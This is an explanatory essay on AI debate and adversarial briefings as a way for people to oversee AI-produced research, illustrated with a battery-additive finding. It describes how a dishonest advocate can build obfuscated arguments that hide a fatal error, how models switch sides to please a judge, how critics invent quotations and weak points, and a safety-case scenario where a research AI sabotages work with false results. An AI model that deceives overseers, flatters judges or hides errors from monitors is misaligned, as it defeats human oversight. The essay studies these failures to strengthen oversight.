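A rebuttal can answer only what the other side has raised. In the director's briefing, the defending model has no reason to mention a flaw in the finding that the attacking model missed. The disclosure models described earlier assume that some party knows the damaging fact and benefits from revealing it. If the attacking model doesn't notice that most of the treated cells came from the new production line, the director may read both cases and a round of replies without learning of it.

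Suppose the attacking model finds a serious flaw 70% of the time. If the decision-maker adds a second critic that is just as good and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, both will miss the flaw only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time, so the chance that she hears about it rises to 91%. If the second critic misses exactly the same flaws, the chance stays at 70%.

### What critics miss together

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 71. Together, the general-purpose models, which included at least nine versions of different models, found 91, about as many as two independent critics as good as GPT-5.5 would find. If their misses had been unrelated, nine critics with those scores would have missed about one error in 2,000 rather than nine in 100, so some errors were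 evidently hard for all of them. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

Two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. For all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. He removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but none of the systems did. The battery system might similarly have tried forty ways of comparing the cells and reported only the most favourable one. No sentence would reveal this, so neither advocate could quote one.

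Access to the system's working records should help. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which audits of AI-produced research were 53.7% accurate when based on the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate with records of how the system had done the work. Half the cases were flawed, so auditors who saw only the manuscript did little better than guessing.

A 70% detection rate is realistic for a strong critic looking for planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), rates for general errors in astrophysics papers ranged from under 3% for the weakest systems to 82% for the best. Human reviewers in controlled trials found a quarter to a third of planted errors, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Real errors may be harder to find. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that in a 2025 test on 91 real errors from published papers, no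 model found more than 21%. Today's models would probably find more, but the director shouldn't assume that a score on planted errors applies to her records.

### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so frequent agreement doesn't show that they tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this when comparing 130 models, and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of four-option questions, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked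 wrong options at random. More accurate models again made more similar errors.

Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues could not test debate because they had no good way to measure similarity in free text. Answer options may also hide shared failures, because a model can pick the right answer from a list without having to come up with it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that shared failures became more common when models had to answer graduate-level science questions without options. All the models failed on the same 12.7% of those questions. The director's critic also has to find flaws without a list to choose from.

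Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted about 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time understates how often a large group fails together. However, 17 problems is a small number, and faulty questions can contribute to shared failures. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions that possibility for the six of 46 science questions that all four of its models got wrong.

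Shared mistakes harm a vote more than a search for flaws. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences were related. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote fails when most models share a mistake, but a debate before a human can succeed if just one model notices the flaw, provided the human recognises that this model is right.

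Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For two critics that each miss 30% of flaws, the chance that both miss the same flaw is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. Gorbett and colleagues estimated ρ with simple classifiers that read the internal states of 15 open models. In one version of the test, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured ρ for repeated answers from a single model comparing pairs of texts. The next table applies these correlations to the director's critics only as an illustration, because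 neither team measured how often models miss flaws in research.

| Two critics, each finding 70% of flaws | ρ | Chance that at least one finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 0 | 91% |
| Different model families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 86% |
| Same model family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 83% |
| One Qwen3 model asked twice (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 71% |
| Identical misses | 1 | 70% |

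Using a different model is therefore much better than asking the same one again, but choosing it from another family adds only a few points and usually matters less than the critic's skill. Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit in their own data. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families, and the order reversed slightly with a second type of classifier.

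A human critic's mistakes might overlap less with a model's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading model families had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But a reviewer who finds only 30% of planted errors would raise the director's chance from 70% to at most 79%, even if the reviewer's misses were unrelated to the model's. An engineer from her own plant could help more than this suggests, because he may know things about the new line that nobody wrote down.

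### A false case whose error nobody can locate

Sometimes the attacking model has good reason to think a case is wrong but can't say where, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems, with people as the advocates and judges. Advocates for wrong answers could often build a long argument with a fatal error that an equally expert opponent could not find.

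To build such an argument for a false statement *F*, an advocate picks another statement *A* that seems about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. The opponent knows that there is an error but has only an even chance of picking the false claim. The advocate can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

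The judge then hears one side say that every step looks sound and the other say that some step must be wrong. She might hear the same about a long argument that is correct. If she perfectly checks ten of the 1,024 claims, chosen at random, she has about a 1% chance of finding the error.

The prime-counting example described earlier avoided this problem because the honest advocate had the correct count for every range. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related case where the honest advocate lacks such knowledge. A fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest advocate can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that no range contains a factor. To pick the range where this is false, the honest advocate would have to find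 a factor, which may be practically impossible.

One remedy is to make the advocate write out the whole argument in steps a person can check, as the 2023 protocol for doubly-efficient debate requires. That gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument. It may also be impossible, because a calculation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in a form that people can judge, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

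In prover-estimator debate, the opponent, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to claims instead of having to pick out a false one. Suppose the first model, the prover, supports its answer with ten claims, and one is false but neither model can identify it. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to choose one and would be wrong nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead estimate that exactly one of the ten is false, so that each has a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion fails. The prover then has to choose a claim and state whether its probability is too high or too low, and its reward depends on how far off the estimate is. If the prover can't locate the false claim, it will usually choose a true one, for which 90% is only ten points too low. If it then supports that claim with ten more in the same way, the next estimate it challenges will be off by about one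 point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. Their guarantee that an honest prover can win also assumes that the prover can answer every question its argument raises and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ (a different ρ from the correlation above) if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to hold has a ρ of 10, because a 2% chance of error in each can add up to a 20% chance of changing the conclusion. If two-thirds of a set of studies support a conclusion and a simple majority is enough, ρ is only 4.

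The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so a fragile argument leaves very little reward to train on. Each extra claim per step also multiplies the estimator's work by roughly eight. If only fragile arguments support a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer because it cannot distinguish those arguments from obfuscated false ones.

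An earlier version of the paper defined the stability condition differently, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it. The guarantee is an average over many training questions, so it doesn't cover the director's single decision. She could still apply the reversed burden of proof. If the case for the finding depends on two hundred statistical steps all being right, the attacking model's failure to name a bad one is weak evidence that there isn't one.

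### When the finding is sound

Making the second model attack every finding does more harm when more of the findings are sound. Suppose 95 of 100 findings are sound and the director is right 84% of the time on sound and faulty findings alike. On average, she rejects 4.2 of the five faulty findings and 15.2 of the 95 sound ones, so only 4.2 of her 19.4 rejections, about 22%, are justified. If she had accepted every finding, she would have been right 95% of the time instead of 84%.

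The 84% comes from the story debates between human advocates, where each answer was equally likely to be right. A judge who knows that 95% of findings are sound should need stronger evidence before rejecting one. If the attacking model persuades the judge, the odds that the finding is faulty are multiplied by 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. They rise from 1:19 to about 1:3.6, so the finding is still probably sound.

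Rejecting a finding can still be the right decision if accepting a faulty one would do enough harm. Compared with accepting everything, the briefings prevent 4.2 bad decisions and cause 15.2 lost opportunities. They are worthwhile if one bad decision is more than about 3.6 times (15.2/4.2) as harmful as one lost opportunity. This threshold changes quickly with the share of findings that are faulty.

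| Faulty findings per 100 | Faulty ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Share of rejections that are justified | How many times costlier a bad acceptance must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 5% | 18.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 22% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 12.8 | 57% | 0.8 |
| 57 | 47.9 | 6.9 | 87% | 0.1 |

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites the 2025 evaluation of an AI research system on which the last row is based. Four of the system's seven manuscripts (57%) contained incorrect or invented numbers, and five of its twelve experiments failed to run properly. Seven manuscripts are far too few for a reliable rate, a wrong number doesn't always make a conclusion false, and newer systems probably do better. But the director can't assume that her system is right 95% of the time until somebody has checked a sample of its findings.

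She also loses less if she can order another test instead of rejecting a finding outright. At the original rate of five faulty findings in 100, she would order 19.4 tests to catch 4.2 faulty findings, or between four and five tests for each one caught. If the tests are reliable, they are worthwhile when each costs less than about a fifth of the loss it might prevent. Reanalysing only the cells from the new production line would probably meet that condition easily, since the alternative is committing a pilot line to the finding.

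These sums assume that she judges sound and faulty findings equally well. Requiring a model to attack may change that, as in the fact-checking experiment where a second explanation made people less accurate when the first was right. Telling the attacking model to say only what it can support would help, but it can still argue persuasively when it has no real case.

### Who decides what the question is?

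In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told older models to convince readers that a wrong answer was definitely correct. On common-sense questions, people rated how convincing the wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while those of two other models raised it by at most 0.1. Ajwani and colleagues had chosen wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones, and nobody argued back.

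For questions about whether one sentence follows from another, an AI model classified more than 90% of the explanations as changing the question. For example, one sentence described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and the second described two boys throwing pebbles into water. The second clearly follows from the first. GPT-4 argued that it did not because it left out the boys' clothes, which changed the question to whether the second sentence was complete.

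The attacking model in the battery case could do the same by moving from "Does the additive make cells last longer?" to "Has anyone proved that it does?" The finding might be true but unproven. An opponent can object to the switch only if the original question made clear how much evidence is enough, so whoever writes the question settles part of the dispute before either model argues.

The choice between accepting and rejecting can also leave out a better answer. The additive might extend cell life by 8% instead of 20%, or work only in cells from the new line. The best decision might be to make two hundred matched cells and wait six months. Neither advocate has an incentive to suggest any of these, because doing so would mean giving up part of the position it has to defend. Irving and colleagues let the agents state their own answers, so a third answer could at least enter the debate. Most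 later experiments gave the judge two answers, one of them correct, so their accuracy figures don't show how judges would do when both sides are wrong.

### Should the models choose their own sides?

Assigning sides creates another difficulty, because a model may have to argue against what it would otherwise say. Carro, Mester and colleagues examined this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (October 2025), a year before their experiments with human judges. They asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer when the wording changed. They treated each model's stable answer as its belief. The models then debated both sides before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

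All four models won more often when they argued for their own view. This supports the hope that lying is harder than telling the truth, but the questions had no correct answers, so "lying" here only means arguing against one's own beliefs. A simpler explanation may be that the judge tended to share the models' opinions, in which case they would have won more often with their own views even if they argued no better. The judge's opinion apparently mattered a great deal, since the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing.

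In a separate comparison, GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's own view and one against it, without labels showing which was which. It usually rated the argument against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The director therefore can't tell from the quality of the writing which case a model would have chosen to defend.

One reply is to let advocates choose their sides, as in the original proposal and in the open debates that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024. The director would then learn something from the fact that a critic objects. Prover-estimator debate goes further by giving the second model no side. But critics that are free to agree may rarely do so. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and found 71 of the planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked.

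A model may also choose its side to suit the judge. Carro and colleagues told models that the judge had a personality likely to favour the view the models disagreed with, and asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. If a director shows that she hopes the additive works, she could end up with two models arguing for it.

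Even if she hides her hopes, two models that agree may share a mistake. On three of the question sets that Gorbett and colleagues used, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. If she lets the models choose their sides and both endorse the finding, she has no opposing case to read, and both may have missed the flaw she most needs to hear about. As a compromise, she could ask each model privately for its view and its confidence before assigning sides. She would then know whether the attacking model was arguing against its own view, and she would still have an opposing case to read.

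## How would such a briefing be run for a decision about AI-produced research?

Researchers have tested several parts of a two-sided briefing separately, but no experiment described so far combined them all or involved a real decision about AI-produced research, so the battery director would have to put the procedure together herself.

She first words the question so that the attacking model can't win just by arguing that the finding is unproven. She asks whether the additive by itself probably makes cells last at least 15% longer. She also allows a third answer, to run another test.

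### One briefing, step by step

Before opening either case, she writes down how likely she thinks the finding is to be true, say 70%, and what would change her mind. Participants in the experiments in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and by Carro and colleagues also recorded a first answer, which let the researchers count the people who gave up a right one. Because everyone did this regardless of the format that followed, the results don't show whether this step makes people more accurate. It could even make them less willing to change their minds.

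The two models then write their cases at the same time, under the same length limit, with a link to the test records behind each factual claim. She reads both before replying to either. This step has the best support, since people in the COVID-19 study abandoned right answers about half as often after a debate as after consultancy. A colleague reads the two cases in the opposite order, in case the order affects the verdict, and gives a separate verdict before the two of them talk. However, the debates that Carro and colleagues used were at most 600 words long, so the benefit may not hold in a much longer dispute over six years of records.

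Next, she writes the main dispute as a single question, here whether treated cells outlast untreated ones from the same production line. She asks both models for records that bear on it and gives no weight to objections without them. In *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026), Yule Guttenbeil, a lawyer who asks AI to attack strong legal documents, reports that it nearly always makes up weak points instead of finding real ones. That is one person's experience, but the critics that Google DeepMind trained against a weakened AI judge also invented quotations.

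The support for demanding evidence is indirect. Most judges of the 2024 story debates said they relied mainly on quotations, but no human experiment has compared judges who insist on evidence with judges who don't.

Someone outside the exchange then checks one claim. The director picks the claim most likely to change her decision and gives it to an engineer, along with the raw records but neither model's argument. Suppose the engineer gets these results:

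| Production line | Average life, treated cells | Average life, untreated cells | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,250 cycles | 1,160 cycles | 8% |
| Old | 1,000 cycles | 930 cycles | 8% |
| Both together | 1,200 cycles | 1,000 cycles | 20% |

The additive appears to help by about 8% on either line. The combined figure is 20% because 80% of the treated cells, but only 30% of the untreated ones, came from the new line, which makes longer-lasting cells anyway. The defending model was right that the additive helps on the new line, and the attacking model was right that the new line explains most of the original result. Because they were arguing opposite sides, neither model had a reason to propose 8%.

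Debate helped the AI judges that tested a critic's claims, but the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Recalculating a result from raw data may work better than reading more about it, but no experiment has tested this kind of outside check in a briefing. The engineer should also ask for a list of every comparison the system ran, because AI reviewers tend to miss what a report leaves out.

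Finally, she decides or declines to decide. The finding falls short of 15%, but a cheap additive that adds 8% may still be worth having. She could keep the rival project open and order a batch of matched cells before committing the pilot line.

If the check had settled less, she could have used her confidence to decide whether to leave the question open. In Carro and colleagues' study, verdicts given with confidence below 85 out of 100 were right only about 56% of the time, so people would have lost little by leaving those questions open. But the researchers applied this cutoff after the verdicts were in, and people might report their confidence differently if a low number let them decline to answer. In the 2022 experiment that did let judges abstain, reading the arguments did not reduce their errors.

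She records her final probability, her main reason and a date for comparing both with the results from aged cells. Without a set date she may never make the comparison, and people in an experiment described earlier learned which adviser to trust only if they later saw the right answers.

### Why research is harder to judge than the tested claims

The researchers had an answer key in every experiment that measured accuracy. Carro and colleagues chose topics with verifiable answers. They kept the questions simple in structure and avoided long chains of reasoning, so that the questions were difficult only for people who didn't know the subject. The director has no answer key, so she can't work out how often she is right, or whether she beats the deference baseline, until the cells have aged.

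The outputs also contain many claims. Suppose a result depends on 30 claims and she judges each one correctly 98% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of getting all 30 right. The advocates can reduce this problem by focusing on the few claims that matter most, but then she depends on them to choose the right ones.

Many research questions have more than two possible answers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) give the example of deciding how an AI agent that operates a computer should store information. They expect such a task to take a person 5 to 15 days, and several designs might be acceptable. They also note that some research judgments are hard to defend step by step. An experienced chemist may sense that a line of work is a dead end because she has seen many similar ones fail, but an advocate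 may have no argument that would convey this to someone else.

Another problem with splitting a large question into small ones is that a word can change meaning between the parts. In the battery case, "lasts longer" might refer to charging cycles in one part and to years on a shelf in another. Each part could then be true and the conclusion still false. Buhl and colleagues warn that a judge who sees only one part would miss the change in meaning.

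### A safety case that depends on human judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. In their scenario, the company sends a question to a datacentre with no outside connection. The system works there for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

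The system has learned to be honest through debate training, and its training continues while it is in use. A version trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. The argument that this is safe has four parts:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best way of playing the debate game.
2. A system that plays this way gives wrong answers only rarely.
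3. Continued training keeps errors rare while the company uses the system.
4. A small share of errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second part relies on the assumptions about human judges. One is that people's answers to the small questions at the end of a debate do not contain too much systematic error. People don't judge every debate themselves, and a model imitates their verdicts instead, so another assumption is that it imitates them accurately.

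To test the assumption about people, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. They say this might not be enough, because nobody knows how small the error needs to be, people who judge mathematics well may not judge other questions well, and people may have biases that no one has identified. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. UK AISI notes that Anthropic's research agenda also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

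Repeated debates cannot remove this weakness. Suppose the checker debates each paper five times, and each debate independently reaches the right verdict 84% of the time. A false paper would pass all five debates about one time in 10,000, though a sound one would pass all five only 42% of the time. But if people consistently miss a certain kind of flaw, and the imitating model has learned to miss it too, a paper with that flaw could pass every time.

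The fourth part of the argument doesn't fit the director's decision well. It works in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where it takes many bad actions to do serious damage and retraining can correct the system in the meantime. The director, however, can lose a pilot line and a rival project through one mistake. Even for the low-stakes setting, Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument from their sketch with the techniques available in 2025.

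*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. They tend to justify a system once developers have built it, whereas a traditional safety case helps engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The same criticism would apply to a briefing that the director files away after her verdict. If treated cells begin to fail early in the pilot line, she should be able to return to the claim this contradicts and reopen the decision.

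### How much of a person's time does it take?

A theoretical result from February 2026 suggests a judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read to reach the right verdict, provided the honest advocate argues perfectly. The count includes bits from both the original data and the debate.

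Their method resembles a cross-examination. Suppose a computation has *s* small steps, each of which combines two bits into one. One advocate writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes about log₂(*s*) bits, then the claimed result and its two inputs, which take three more. The total is

log₂(*s*) + 3.

For a computation with a million steps, that is about 23 bits. If the opponent can't point to a wrong step, the judge accepts the result.

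The main theorem extends this well beyond computations that someone could write out in full. It covers PSPACE/poly, which is roughly the class PSPACE described earlier with some extra information supplied for each input size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this class contains exactly the problems for which the judge needs to read only O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the size of the input. Each doubling of the input therefore raises the limit by only a fixed number of bits. They also prove that if the answer depends on all of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, or about 20 bits for a million-bit input.

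Twenty-three bits is less than three characters of ordinary computer text, so it doesn't measure how much a person has to understand. The theory assumes that the judge already knows what the computation is and how its steps fit together, and that she never misreads a bit. It doesn't count the advocates' time or the length of what they write. At the end, the judge knows that one step is wrong, but she may not know what the computation was for.

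In the battery case, the engineer could confirm a wrong sum by looking at a few numbers, but could not settle that way whether it is fair to compare cells from two production lines. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts, and how the number of queries would change if the judge had to supply human value judgments.

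The time people took in experiments is a better guide to how long a briefing would take. In the COVID-19 study, sessions averaged about 11 minutes, even though the claim was usually one sentence and the verdict was only true or false. The next table compares this with two experiments described earlier.

| Task | Time for one claim or question | Time for twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Read one AI explanation of a claim | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
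| Read Wikipedia passages about a claim | 2.5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Question one or two AI models about a COVID-19 claim | 11 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Research an AI's answer online | 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

A judge who spent 11 minutes on each claim would need five and a half hours for the 30 claims in a paper-length result. A datacentre that produced a paper every 12 hours would therefore need more than one full-time judge, even if claims about battery statistics took no longer to judge than claims about face masks. The engineer would also have to spend time on the director's outside check.

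Scientific conferences already have to make a very large number of decisions. According to Perfil's *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si* (2026), the AI conference NeurIPS received more than 30,700 submissions in 2026. Spending 11 minutes on one disputed claim in each paper would take one person over 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

The director can't give every finding a full briefing, so she should save it for decisions that would be hard to reverse. For the rest, a single critique that makes a claim she can test may give her most of the benefit, as it did for AI judges of programming problems. If a finding only affects which experiment to run next, she could skip the briefing and run the experiment.

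### A review that looks thorough

A limited search found no laboratory, agency or court that had used opposing AI briefings to make a decision in 2026. The closest court example uses a single AI system. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that in February, Los Angeles County's superior court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand. The tool drafts orders and writes research memos, and judges have used it mainly in civil cases.

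A commercial product described by Thomson Reuters compares the answers of several models and treats disagreement as a sign that the user should slow down, but it doesn't assign sides to the models. In the public sector, the University of Birmingham's *Agents Who Argue* workshop brought researchers and practitioners together in July 2025 to discuss how groups of AI models might support government decisions. Yin and colleagues describe their proposal for models that deliberate over evidence as a long-term research agenda.

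Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants rated the algorithm deciding alone as less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer removed this difference, even when the reviewer did very little.

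The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. According to a seminar summary of an earlier version, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers compared thorough and brief human reviews, and a brief review was enough to close the gap overall.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human review makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate. Their participants judged legal procedures, not research decisions, and none saw a two-sided briefing. But a briefing with two cases, a set of replies and a signed verdict would probably look more careful than a judge glancing at one recommendation. If people already accept such a brief review as fair, the company's board or its customers are unlikely to notice when the director has signed without checking anything, so their approval is not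 evidence that the briefing works.

The director may also not notice that her review has become a habit, since it can still feel careful. An auditor could use her written record to see whether her first and final views ever differ, how long she spent and whether anyone did the outside check. But she could fill in such a record without much thought.

Her staff could run a more demanding test by occasionally slipping in a finding they know is false, for example by swapping the labels on two batches of cells, and telling her before she acts on it. She might catch these errors more easily than real mistakes, as with the planted errors in tests of AI reviewers. But if she accepts the altered findings about as often as the genuine ones, the briefings aren't helping her tell them apart.
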